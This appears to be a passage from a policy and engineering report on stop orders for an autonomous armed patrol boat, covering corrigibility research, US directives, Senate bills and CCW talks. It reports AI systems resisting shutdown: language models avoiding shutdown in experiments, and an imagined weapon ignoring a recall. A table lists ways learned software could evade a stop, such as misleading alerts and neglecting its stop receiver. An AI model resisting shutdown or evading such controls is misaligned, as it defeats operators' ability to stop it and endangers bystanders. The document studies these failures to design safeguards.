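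An enemy who forges stop orders makes the problem worse. The theory assumes that the more useful an action is, the less likely the human is, on average, to press the switch, but an enemy would send forged stops when an attack would be most useful. Software that expected many forgeries would therefore have reason to discount genuine stops too.

Designers can't solve this by making the boat extremely unsure of everything, because too much uncertainty makes a system ineffective, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out a more basic assumption, that the system is already trying to serve the human's goals, and getting it to do so is an unsolved problem.

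The off-switch game is a good argument for having the boat propose attacks and wait for an answer. But it's a poor basis for obeying stop orders, because the boat should hold fire even when it estimates that the operator is wrong.

### Recent work on systems that accept shutdown

Some newer proposals try to make obedience independent of such calculations. *Corrigibility Transformation* offers a way to alter any goal so that a system pursuing it shuts down when told to and neither prevents nor causes the order. Designers then don't have to get the goal right first, but a boat that obeys every stop order can still pursue a terrible goal when it isn't under one.

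*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as a special case of helping a human whose wishes are uncertain. "Non-Archimedean" here means that one consideration can outweigh another infinitely, so that no number of successful missions could justify evading a stop. This resembles the fixed order of precedence among the boat's rules. The known danger of such a ranking, Soares and colleagues warn, is that a system told to preserve its shutdown function above all else might use its resources to check repeatedly that it can shut down. The boat should test its stop receiver before a patrol and at intervals, but not so often that testing interferes with the patrol.

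Another approach is to train a system to have no preference about how long it operates. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment by Carissa Cullen and colleagues in which software moves around a small grid collecting coins and can press a button to delay its shutdown. The training rewards it for choosing at random between short and long runs, and for collecting as many coins as it can in whichever run it gets. With two possible lengths, its neutrality score is 1 if it picks each half the time and about 0.47 if it picks the longer one 90% of the time. The trained software came close to the best possible scores for both neutrality and coins collected in the time available.

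Thorstad objects that neutrality about run length reduces performance. If a short run offers one coin and a long run offers 100, the neutral system averages about 50 and an ordinary one gets 100. A navy might accept that loss more readily than most owners, since an uncrewed boat is supposed to be expendable. But the boat still has to return for fuel, and a system that was strictly neutral about how long it operated would have no reason to do so. *Corrigibility Transformation* also criticizes the method because the system plans as if even a tiny chance of continuing after a shutdown order were certain.

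Thorstad also doubts the general claim that advanced AI will be hard to stop. Several of the theoretical arguments describe a system that nobody has yet asked to stop, and a request would give it new information. Thorstad's dog, for example, wants to eat something off the pavement but drops it when told to. In experiments, some language models have avoided a shutdown to finish a task, although, according to Thorstad, clearer instructions greatly reduced this.

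Thorstad's argument, however, is about existential catastrophe, and he grants that some systems will resist in some situations. A navy needs the stop to work even when only one fishing boat is at risk. Thorstad does endorse giving systems plenty of practice with shutdown requests during training. That would make sense for the navy's own boat too, with stops that arrive late, for no obvious reason, and in the middle of an attack that seems to be going well.

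### Putting the stop outside the learned software

*Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Colijn and Podar, 2025) describes an imagined weapon with orders to "defend at all costs". Its commanders try to recall it as tension eases, but it treats the recall as contradicting its mission and carries on. The paper offers no real case, and the scenario assumes that the learned software interprets the recall. Designers can avoid this by sending the stop order to a separate circuit that cuts power to the gun. The circuit should have its own receiver and battery, and the learned software should have no way to change it.

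Carey and Everitt allow for such a circuit in their model, which separates the system's decision to obey from the shutdown itself so that a human can simply "pull the plug". They also show why it isn't enough. Safe shutdown requires a system that stops when told, a human who knows when to give the order, and a stop that does no harm in itself. A separate circuit guarantees only the first, and only for the equipment it controls. The learned software could still get round it in several ways, most of which have fairly simple countermeasures:

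| What the software could learn to do | Countermeasure outside the software |
|---|---|
| Fire before the operator can react | The circuit enforces a minimum wait between alert and shot |
| Stay where the radio link is poor | The gun locks when permissions stop arriving |
| Send misleading alerts | The operator also gets the raw camera picture |
| Neglect the stop receiver | The circuit tests itself, and a failed test locks the gun |
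| Ram a craft after a stop | A simple autopilot takes over the steering |
| Release a drone that can't be stopped | Every drone carries its own stop circuit |

The minimum wait shouldn't apply to incoming missiles. The autopilot needs its own collision sensors so that it doesn't depend on the software it replaces.

Any such list covers only what the designers have thought of. Soares and colleagues consider it "unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a clever enough system may find a gap. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study, similarly holds that AI, unlike other machines, can model its own stop mechanism and act to defeat it. These warnings matter much more for a weapon run by a general-purpose AI that can write software or send persuasive messages. A patrol boat needs neither ability, and leaving them out makes the list far more likely to be complete.

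It also helps to stop the learning before the boat goes to sea. Riedl and Harrison trained software in a small grid world where it could disable its stop button. When nobody had used the button during training, the software scored 9,967 points in an uninterrupted trial. When a simulated human then began using it, the score fell to 5,655, but the software never disabled the button because it was no longer learning.

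Freezing the software preserves any bad behaviour it has already learned, and the protection lasts only until the next update. If engineers retrain the boat on its patrol records and count every stopped mission as a failure, each update brings back the original incentive to work against stop orders. They should leave stopped missions out of the mission score and have people review each one. If the operator was right to stop the boat, engineers can label the recording as a fishing crew and use it to train the camera software.

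## National rules and how a reviewer checks them

Before the patrol boat goes to sea, somebody who didn't design it should check that its rules comply with national policy and that its stop order works. In the United States, the main policy is Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon first issued it in 2012 and, as of March 2026, had last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Congress, because a directive isn't a law.

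### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The U.S. Department of Defense doesn't define this phrase. According to Just Security, the U.S. mission to the UN described it in 2016 as deliberately vague, because the right level depends on where the weapon operates. Vagueness is reasonable in a policy that covers both missile defences and patrol boats, but it gives a reviewer nothing to measure.

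Other requirements are more specific:

- Trained operators must have clear procedures to activate and deactivate the weapon's functions, and a display that shows its status.
- The weapon must complete each attack within a time and area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from the operator.
- Hardware and software must pass realistic tests against an adversary who is trying to defeat them.
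- Lawyers must review any plan to acquire or modify the weapon.

There is no separate rule for a lost link. Jamming and poor communications appear only in the definition of a "failure", and designers must keep the probability and consequences of failures low.

The limits on time and area fill part of this gap. Suppose the boat may attack a craft only inside a marked zone, and the craft leaves the zone after the link has failed. The boat can't get further input from its operator, so it has to break off. But if the craft stays inside the zone, this rule doesn't require the boat to stop, even though its operator can no longer see or prevent the attack. Under the definition of failure, minimising risk doesn't mean "never engaging targets", so a designer could defend having the boat either continue the attack or break off.

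### Who has to approve the boat

Some autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The officials check, among other things, that people can exercise judgment over the use of force, that lawyers have reviewed the weapon, and that somebody will monitor it in service. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told Breaking Defense that a working group prepares the paperwork and the senior officials make the decision.

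Whether the patrol boat needs this review depends on how the navy intends to use it.

| What the boat may do | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Attack only craft an operator has selected, with no autonomous mode | Exempt |
| Under supervision, attack equipment to protect itself | Exempt |
| Under supervision, attack equipment to stop a sudden or massed attack on a crewed ship | Exempt |
| Under supervision, attack equipment to keep a channel clear | Required |
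| Select people as targets by itself | Required |
| Fire its gun autonomously with no operator able to intervene | Required |

The second and third rows show that the exemption is wider for defending an uncrewed vessel than for defending a crewed ship, although the case for using force is much weaker when no crew is at risk. A weapon defending a crewed ship is exempt only when used for "local defense" against time-critical or saturation attacks, and neither limit applies to a weapon defending an uncrewed vessel. The drafters may have been thinking of incoming missiles and drones, but the wording would also cover a boat that shoots at another boat.

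Before development and again before fielding, officials must document that an exemption applies, and a reviewer should ask for that document early. It should also cover lost links, because the second and third rows assume that an operator can intervene. If the boat has a mode in which it keeps firing without a link, a careful reviewer would treat it as unsupervised and send it for senior review.

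The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The directive's separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply.

### What it leaves open on self-preservation

The directive has no rule on how much a weapon's survival is worth, whether the weapon must try to withdraw before it fires, or who may order it to accept its own loss. The exemption for uncrewed vessels determines who reviews a weapon that defends them, but the law and the rules of engagement determine when the weapon may fire.

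The directive also doesn't distinguish a stop override from a fire override. It requires a way to deactivate functions, but a boat could comply with that and still let one person lift its limits on firing. The rule that two people must authorise a fire override, for example, would have to come from the navy.

### The order to revise the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. In July, Just Security described the update as pending. It's unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so a reviewer should start by confirming which text is in force.

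The memorandum calls for AI systems that respect the chain of command and are "controllable", meaning people can monitor them and take corrective action. It also blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and calls on the military to adopt AI faster. A revision could follow both instructions and still leave out self-preservation, since the memorandum doesn't mention it.

One passage does affect overrides directly, by requiring that no company be able to disable or materially change an AI system that troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. The patrol boat's manufacturer therefore can't keep a private stop code. This is sensible because an enemy could steal such a code. But if the manufacturer discovers a dangerous fault, it will have to persuade the navy to stop the boats.

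### Two Senate bills

Two Senate bills would put stop requirements into law if Congress passes them. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, on 8 June 2026, and it went to the Armed Services Committee. Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed drafted the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, and the text on Coons's website has no bill number.

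| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | HALO Act | Coons–Reed bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the weapon | Procedures to deactivate functions | Procedures to terminate and disable all functions | A means to disengage or deactivate |
| Lost link | No separate rule | No targets that an operator hasn't selected | No separate rule |
| Supervised defence of an uncrewed vessel against equipment | Exempt from senior review | Exempt from senior review, but the design rules still apply | Exempt from the review, the tests and the stop requirement |

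The last cell shows a serious flaw in the Coons–Reed bill. The bill requires a means to deactivate weapons that behave in unintended or illegal ways, but exempts supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vessels against equipment. The patrol boat would fall under this exemption whenever it fired to save itself. A supervised weapon has an override by definition, but the bill wouldn't require anyone to test that override.

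The bill also has an exception for weapons that nobody continuously monitors. The defense secretary would have to determine that such a weapon is safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, then notify the congressional defense committees, any of which could object within 30 days. This is a better kind of exception because somebody has to justify each weapon.

The HALO Act comes much closer to what the patrol boat needs, particularly on lost links. The 2012 version of the directive had a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms, and the bill would extend it to autonomous ones. But the bill only bars the weapon from engaging individual targets, or "general classes" of targets, that an operator hasn't previously selected. An operator who told the boat in the morning to attack fast craft has arguably selected a class, so the bill might still let the boat attack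 a fishing crew that afternoon while its radio was jammed. Congress could close this gap by limiting the exception to individual craft that an operator has looked at.

Another clause would require a commander's review before a weapon takes actions "contravening applicable law". Read alone, it implies that a commander could approve an illegal attack, a kind of fire override that nobody should have. The drafters probably didn't intend this, because a later section forbids any use of AI that breaks the law of armed conflict, but they should still delete the phrase.

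The bill sensibly exempts automatic defences against incoming missiles and other munitions when there is no time to authorise each shot, provided that death or serious injury isn't a foreseeable result.

### British and NATO rules

Britain's 2022 policy on military AI, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can either supervise the weapon live or set limits on it beforehand. A boat with no working stop order might therefore comply if its limits were tight enough. That seems acceptable for a torpedo with a short run, but a boat that patrols near fishing grounds for weeks needs both a working stop order and tight limits.

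NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes a principle called governability, under which people should be able to detect unintended behaviour and disengage or deactivate the system. The Pentagon's AI principles contain almost the same words. NATO's version is useful when allies operate together, because a British officer may need to stop an American boat. But it doesn't specify how quickly the system must stop or what should happen when the communications link fails.

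### Criticism of the directive and the Pentagon's reasoning

Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, has criticised the directive for requiring human judgment instead of meaningful human control. For example, an officer can exercise careful judgment when setting the patrol boat's limits in the morning and have no control over the boat by noon. Human Rights Watch has also objected to the waiver and to the directive binding only the Department of Defense.

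The Pentagon responds that it never meant the directive to be a ban. Horowitz told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", and called the 2023 changes relatively minor. On this view, a flexible standard with senior review lets officials judge each weapon on its merits, and a fixed standard of control might rule out useful defences against missiles.

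The argument for flexibility is good for missile defence. It is weaker for weapons that don't go through the senior review, because nobody at that level decides what "appropriate" means for them. For the patrol boat, the exemption matters more than the waiver, because an exempt boat doesn't need a waiver.

The Pentagon's account of its practice is also hard to reconcile with its plans. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, covers targeting doctrine approved in April 2026. The doctrine describes a future in which AI starts actions while humans monitor it, and says future wars may require "completely autonomous systems". A Pentagon official replied that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. That may be true of newer AI tools, but Patriot and Aegis have had automatic modes for decades.

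Some evidence suggests that the Pentagon's written rules don't always reach the people who build its systems. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten officials about ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three officials didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, and four said their requirements weren't aligned with the department's responsible AI guidelines. The office that helps teach those guidelines had filled three of its ten posts. The sample was small, some projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. Still, a reviewer shouldn't assume that a team has planned for monitoring just because a policy calls for it.

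### A checklist for the reviewer

None of these rules sets a pass mark for a stop order. A reviewer of the patrol boat could use a list like this one:

| Check | Evidence to ask for | Reason to reject the boat |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | A list of all software that can influence a shot | Nobody has reviewed the targeting software |
| Legal review | A written opinion on the boat's rules in war and in peacetime | The opinion covers only the gun |
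| Overrides | Tests of each order with good, weak, jammed and restored links | The boat fired after a stop reached it |
| Workload | Timed trials with several boats and tired operators | Stops often come after the shot |
| Conflicting orders | A result for every pair of orders | The written rules don't predict the result |
| Updates | A list of changes and repeated tests | The results come from an older version |
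| Records | A reconstruction by somebody who wasn't there | Nobody can tell if the stop came before the shot |

The scope check comes first because the boat may be only part of the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that combines sensor data and selects targets should count as a weapon system in its own right. If a computer ashore labels the small craft as hostile and the boat only aims and fires, a reviewer who tests the boat alone will miss the most dangerous mistakes.

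#### Legal review

Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether using a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. Britain is a party to the protocol. The United States isn't, but it reviews weapons under its own policy.

For an ordinary gun, the lawyer mainly asks whether the weapon is banned or can't be aimed at a particular target. On the patrol boat, software selects the gun's targets, so the lawyer also needs to know the rules for when the boat may use force to protect itself, what it does by default when it loses its communications link, and how often its camera mistakes fishing boats for attackers. The boat will probably spend most of its life in peacetime, when the armed-conflict rules on targeting enemies don't apply, so the lawyer's opinion should cover peacetime too.

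Pressure to finish quickly could make this harder. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo in September 2026 calling for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within ten days of lawyers receiving the required information. Ten days may be enough to review a radio jammer. If the patrol boat's gun is reviewed under this process as a counter-drone weapon, the reviewer should make sure that nobody treats the result as approval to fire on crewed craft.

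#### What 300 successful stops prove

Suppose testers send the boat 300 stop orders and it obeys every one. The tests show, with 95% confidence, only that its failure rate is below about 1%. A boat that ignored an average of one order in 100 would still have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of obeying all 300.

In general, if *n* independent tests produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence is

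1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

| Tests with no failures | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A 1% failure rate is too high for a fleet. If each of 20 boats receives one stop command a week, the navy sends 1,040 a year, and about ten could fail. If one of the 300 tests fails, the testers can no longer claim a rate below 1%. They would need about 473 tests with only that one failure to support the claim, and they should find out why that test failed before running more.

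The result also holds only for the conditions tested. Three hundred successful stops in calm water with a clear radio link don't show whether the weapon would stop under jamming. If the testers divide the 300 tests equally among six conditions, each gets 50, and the limit for each rises to 5.8%. Repeating an identical test in simulation adds almost no evidence, because the same software given the same inputs will usually do the same thing.

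Testers can reduce the burden by testing the stop program separately. The program is small enough for engineers to test every state, so they can use most of the 300 trials to test the radio, the wiring and the timing, which vary from one trial to the next.

#### Jamming and overload

A jamming test should check that the gun locks when the operator's permissions stop arriving. Testers should also try partial jamming, which is easier to overlook. If permissions and stop commands travel on different frequencies, an enemy could block only the stop commands. The boat would still receive permissions and could fire after its operator had tried to stop it. To prevent this, the operator's station should stop sending permissions as soon as anyone presses stop. Testers can check for this safeguard by disabling only the stop channel.

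Overload tests need real operators. A machine that sends 300 stop commands on schedule tests the radio and the gun lock, but not whether a person supervising ten boats would press the button in time. If the equipment carries out 99% of stop commands and operators press the button in time in 90% of the cases that call for it, the boat stops in about 89% of those cases. Perfect equipment would raise that only to 90%. The trials should include several alerts at once and occasional false labels from the software, because automation bias won't show up if the software is always right.

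The HALO Act says only that tests "may include" whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment. That test should be compulsory for a weapon that relies on a human to stop it.

Who runs the tests also matters. The Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would create a command for autonomous systems with its own operational test authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Its testers would know the weapons well, but they would work for the organisation that wants to use them. Support for the command looked uncertain in early December 2026, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. If Congress creates it, someone outside the command should be able to repeat the stop tests.

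#### Conflicting orders

Testers can use the boat's order of precedence to predict the result of most conflicts and write it down before each trial. For example, if the operator sends a stop while two other people send a fire override, the boat should hold fire.

But the precedence rules don't cover two people who disagree about where the boat should go, such as a ship's captain who orders it to stay and an operator who orders it to withdraw. The commander could settle this by giving priority to the captain whenever the boat is protecting the ship, since the captain's crew is in danger. Such gaps are a good reason to test every pair of orders, including pairs that seem unlikely.

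Testers should also vary the timing of the stop. A stop that arrives a tenth of a second after the gun fires can't recall that shot, but it should prevent the next one. The navy needs to know the last moment a stop still works, and the operator's display should count down to it.

#### Software updates

An update can break a stop that used to work. The directive requires new tests to show that changes haven't degraded critical safety features and to look for new operating states. It also refers to a "state transition matrix", a table of how a system can move from one state to another. If the boat has five modes, there are 20 possible changes between them. Adding a sixth mode, such as escorting a ship, brings the total to 30, and the stop has to work during each of the ten new changes.

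A weapon that has passed senior review needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. The directive doesn't define "substantially", which makes the rule hard to apply to software that learns. Retraining the camera's software on new pictures may change which boats it classes as hostile without changing any code.

The Coons–Reed bill would make each approval valid for three years and extend it to "substantially similar" variants. A boat updated monthly would receive 36 updates in that time. Even if each version were similar to the one before, the last could be very different from the one approved. Reviewers should compare each update with the approved version, not just with the previous month's.

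Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 add a useful safeguard for code that AI helps to write. People must review and approve any AI-generated change to a safety-critical function, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Developers must also record the models they used. The stop program should be short enough for a reviewer to read all of it after any change, whether a person or an AI made the change.

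Testers don't always have to repeat the 300 stop tests after an update. If the stop runs on a separate circuit that the update doesn't change, the earlier results still count for that circuit, and testers can concentrate on its connections to the new software. If the update does change the circuit, they should start the 300 tests again.

#### Records of each override

The HALO Act would require records of targeting data, the system's decision logic and the operator's actions that are detailed enough for a later review. For each override, the patrol boat's record should include:

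- who sent the order, and when it was sent, received and carried out
- what the operator's screen showed at the time
- what the governor had permitted or forbidden
- the state of the radio link
- the software version.

The boat and the operator's station need synchronised clocks. If the clocks differ by five seconds, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the boat fired before or after it received the stop command.

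The navy should also keep records of alerts that nobody overrode. If operators stop 30% of proposed attacks, the targeting software probably needs work. If they never stop any, either the software is excellent or the operators have stopped checking, and the navy can find out which by inserting false alerts in training.

### Scoring the override

A proposal from October 2026 would turn some of these checks into a number. Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, score how well people control a weapon in five areas, each from 0 to 1. The override scores are:

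- 0 if there is no way to abort
- 0.5 if aborting depends on a channel that may be unavailable during the operation
- 1 if a designated operator can abort at any time.

Intermediate scores are possible. The total is a weighted average, with 30% for override, 25% each for understanding the system and predicting its targets, and 10% each for time to intervene and for audit records.

The researchers made the scale for cyber weapons, such as software that attacks a power grid. They chose the weights themselves and call them illustrative. Eleven real cyber operations scored between 0.19 and 0.66, well below the pass mark of 0.875 for targets with an 85% chance of being civilian. An invented defensive system scored 0.91 and passed. When a language model applied the same criteria in three separate runs, it also failed all eleven operations but gave the invented system only 0.80 to 0.82. The scale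 therefore seems more reliable for identifying poor control than for certifying good control.

A weighted average can also hide a weak override. A weapon with a perfect score in the other four areas and 0.6 for override gets 0.88 overall and passes. Nayak and colleagues therefore recommend checking each score separately as well.

Another limitation is that the scale measures whether the abort channel is available, but not what the weapon does without it. The patrol boat would score about 0.5 for override because its radio can fail. A boat that keeps shooting when its radio fails would get the same score, although the patrol boat is far safer because it locks its gun. With 0.5 for override, almost nothing for its 40 seconds to intervene and full marks elsewhere, the patrol boat would get about 0.75 overall and fail. A reviewer could still use the three override levels to sort designs quickly,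 as long as any boat at 0.5 also has to show that its gun locks when the channel fails.

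## What states have agreed internationally

National rules bind only the country that wrote them, so a fishing crew may meet a patrol boat whose owner follows weaker rules. States have discussed common limits under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for more than a decade. In September 2026, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts adopted by consensus a non-binding report containing elements for a future agreement. In November, the CCW's member states gave experts two more years to turn those elements into an instrument, which may or may not be legally binding.

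The official adoption date is 4 September, although the session ended in the early hours of 5 September, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). The chair, Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had proposed stopping the clock.

### Whether the report covers the patrol boat

Shortly before the adoption, In den Bosch stated for the record that the group understood its characterisation of an autonomous weapon to depend on what a system is capable of doing, according to a United Nations transcript. The group had considered proposals based on a system's purpose or primary function but adopted none. A boat that fires autonomously only to defend itself is therefore covered in the same way as one that searches for targets. The Pentagon's directive, by contrast, does not require its senior review for supervised weapons that defend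 uncrewed vessels.

The chair also explained that people select a "specific group of targets" only if they themselves identify the group, such as a particular formation. If they name only a category and the system picks out the objects, the weapon still counts as autonomous. The patrol boat therefore counts as autonomous, as it does under the Pentagon's definitions.

But the report is mostly about war, not the boat's peacetime patrols. Human Rights Watch says the final text narrowed the applicable law from international law in general to IHL. In den Bosch later described it slightly more broadly, as international law applicable in armed conflict. Either way, the report offers little guidance on peacetime encounters with unidentified craft, where self-protective force is hardest to justify.

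### How the wording on stopping changed

Under the December 2025 draft by the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), states should ensure timely deactivation "and/or" build in a mechanism that automatically destroys, deactivates or neutralises the weapon. They should also ensure that the weapon can't "significantly" change its own mission parameters, including by learning during the mission, without human intervention.

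The list of automatic mechanisms seems to have been removed by 1 September 2026. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of that day's debate, several delegates describe a clause on timely deactivation or neutralisation. A separate clause ruled out substantial changes to mission parameters unless a human made or authorised them. On 3 September, according to that day's United Nations transcript, the chair circulated a revision that replaced words such as "substantially", which he thought ambiguous, with "material".

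The text changed again on the last day. According to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards*, *The Washington Post* reported that U.S. and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising it. They had the group remove requirements for autonomous weapons to be predictable and reliable, along with a reference to ethical considerations. Human Rights Watch also lists explainability, traceability, and design and development among the items removed.

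According to IANS, the two delegations also removed a requirement for humans to review targets that AI had identified. This may overstate the provision. The December draft called for a human to assess legal obligations, particularly concerning the effects of target selection, which wouldn't necessarily involve looking at each target. An operator could have met that requirement by assessing the patrol boat's rules that morning.

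Neither Human Rights Watch nor IANS lists the deactivation clause among the deletions, so some version of it probably survived. But neither quotes it, and the September draft's wording may have changed during the 15 hours of revisions. Designers should therefore take the clause from the adopted report, which UNODA (2026) lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

### What "and/or" would have permitted

The December draft's "and/or" allowed an automatic shut-off instead of a stop order. Suppose the patrol boat's software starts mistaking fishing boats for attackers, and two fishing boats an hour enter its firing zone. The operator discovers the fault ten minutes into the patrol but cannot order the gun to stop. The automatic shut-off will disable the gun six hours after the patrol began, so the boat could attack for another 5 hours and 50 minutes. The table shows how many more crews would be in danger.

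| Design | Meets the December draft? | Crews in danger if the link works | Crews in danger if the link is jammed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop order only | Yes | None | No limit until the ammunition runs out |
| Automatic shut-off only | Yes | About 12 | About 12 |
| Both | Yes | None | About 12 |
| Neither | No | No limit until the ammunition runs out | No limit until the ammunition runs out |

The draft treated the first three designs alike, although only the third endangers as few crews as possible in both situations. Locking the gun within seconds of losing the link would reduce the 12 to nearly zero.

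The wording also set no deadline for the automatic mechanism, because "timely" applied only to deactivation. The CCW's rules on scattered land mines, by contrast, set limits in days.

The wording "and/or" is defensible because a torpedo may have no way to receive orders after launch, which leaves an automatic mechanism as the only available safeguard. But this exception should apply only to weapons that can't receive a stop command and can attack only briefly, so it shouldn't cover a boat with a radio.

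The later wording, which joined deactivation and neutralisation with "or", is better, but it doesn't settle who must be able to do either. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) told the GGE that "can" in the clause means a user must have the ability to do these things but need not always use it, which implies a human with a working control. China pointed out that some small weapons deactivate automatically when they lose their connection. Its proposed wording would have let states include deactivation and self-destruction "as needed", leaving the patrol boat's owner to decide whether it needed a stop at all.

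The U.S. delegation objected to "timely" because IHL sets no abstract time limit on a weapon's operation. It preferred wording from the mines protocol, under which states would neutralise or deactivate a weapon, where feasible, once it no longer served its military purpose. That rule suits a mine left behind after a battle, but it wouldn't help the fishing crew, because the patrol boat about to fire on them by mistake is still serving its military purpose.

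A second, much more useful U.S. proposal called for measures, again "to the extent feasible", to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement. This describes a stop override, whereas the December draft covered only deactivation. The difference matters because a boat that takes two minutes to shut down might count as capable of timely deactivation, but if it can attack every five seconds, it could fire two dozen times before shutting down.

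The weakness is the word "feasible". Stopping the patrol boat is feasible if its designers give it a receiver, a separate circuit to cut power to the gun, and enough warning time for the operator. If they leave these out, the owner can say once the boat is at sea that stopping it isn't feasible. Feasibility should therefore be judged when the boat is designed, so the loss of the references to design and development is more serious than it may look.

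### Who may change the weapon's limits

The clause on mission parameters prevents a weapon from rewriting its own limits. "Material" may be a better test than "significantly" or "substantially". Britain argued on 2 September that lawyers who review weapons are more familiar with the term "material", according to the United Nations transcript. Britain was discussing modifications that call for a new legal review, but the chair adopted the term throughout the text.

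Changing the word doesn't solve the problem of gradual change. Suppose the boat's software may fire at 400 m and learns to increase that distance by 5% a day. A lawyer might call each day's change immaterial, but after 30 days the boat would fire at about 1,730 m, much too far away for an operator to tell a net from a gun. The test should therefore compare the current limits with the ones a person last authorised, not with the previous day's.

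Israel wanted to drop the requirement for human authorisation and forbid only changes that would violate IHL. It argued that software may make lawful updates within limits people have already set. That is true when a boat chooses a new route inside its patrol area. But if the boat's software determines that a wider firing zone is lawful, software that may be mistaken about the craft is also determining whether it may change the rules.

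Belgium raised the opposite problem, that an employee of the manufacturer could approve a change while the weapon was on a mission, because the text required only "a human". It asked for the person to be someone operating the system. The amendment is sensible but wouldn't require a second person. One operator could still widen the patrol boat's target types during an encounter, which would amount to a fire override. A navy that wants two people to authorise such a change will have to write that into its own rules.

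### Türkiye's statement on self-protection

Before states adopted the report, Türkiye listed the understandings on which it would join the consensus. One was that paragraph 36D doesn't rule out autonomous functions that stay within mission parameters a human has already authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". The quotation comes from the United Nations' unofficial transcript, produced by speech-recognition software. Türkiye asked the UN to publish its statement in writing, and that version would be the better source for the exact words.

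Paragraph 36D is evidently the clause on mission parameters, since that clause was 37D in the chair's draft of 3 September. If so, Türkiye's reading is narrower than it sounds, because a rule against changing the parameters doesn't forbid a weapon from acting within them, including to protect itself.

| What the patrol boat does | Does Türkiye's understanding cover it? |
|---|---|
| Steers around rocks or evades a missile | Yes, if its parameters allow the manoeuvre |
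| Withdraws up to a distance the commander set | Yes |
| Shoots down an incoming missile under an authorised rule | Yes |
| Fires on a crewed craft to save itself under an authorised rule | Yes, but the attack may still be illegal |
| Fires outside its authorised zone because it expects to be sunk | No |
| Learns at sea to fire from farther away | No, if the change is material |
| Ignores a stop order to avoid being sunk | No, because the stop withdraws its permission to attack |

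The fourth row is the most worrying because "self-protection" could mean an evasive turn or a burst of gunfire, and Türkiye didn't distinguish them. If a commander sets parameters that allow the boat to protect itself without specifying how, its owner could argue that a human had authorised whatever the boat then did. The parameters should state separately which manoeuvres the boat may make and when, if ever, it may use force to protect itself.

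Even then, complying with paragraph 36D would only show that the boat hadn't changed its own limits. It wouldn't make a fishing crew a lawful target in war or justify killing them in peacetime to save an empty boat.

The chair agreed to record the statement, and no other delegation spoke about it before he suspended the meeting, but that doesn't make it the group's interpretation. Türkiye also said that the report creates no new legal obligations and that the group's work shouldn't be a step towards a binding instrument.

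### Whether humans must always be able to intervene

Much of the September debate concerned an Irish proposal that people should remain able to put their judgment into effect throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore objected that incoming threats can reach an air defence system in seconds, leaving a person no time to intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon reaches a point after which nobody can abort the attack, although software aboard an autonomous weapon may be able to abort it later than a person could.

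Both objections hold for missile defence. On the patrol boat, however, each shot has its own point of no return, so a late stop can still prevent the next shot. Software that can break off an attack helps only if it detects the mistake, and it won't abort if it has classified a fishing crew as attackers with high confidence.

Norway interpreted the Irish idea more practically. People wouldn't need constant direct control of the weapon, but when changed circumstances legally require a new judgment, they must be able to apply that judgment to the weapon. For the boat, an operator who sees children on the craft's deck needs a stop that works at that moment.

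Pakistan drew a related distinction between preparing a mission carefully and being able to stop the weapon. A commander could comply with a rule that required only care and still send a weapon that nobody could restrain. This is a strong argument for also requiring an actual ability to stop the weapon, because a careful plan can be wrong.

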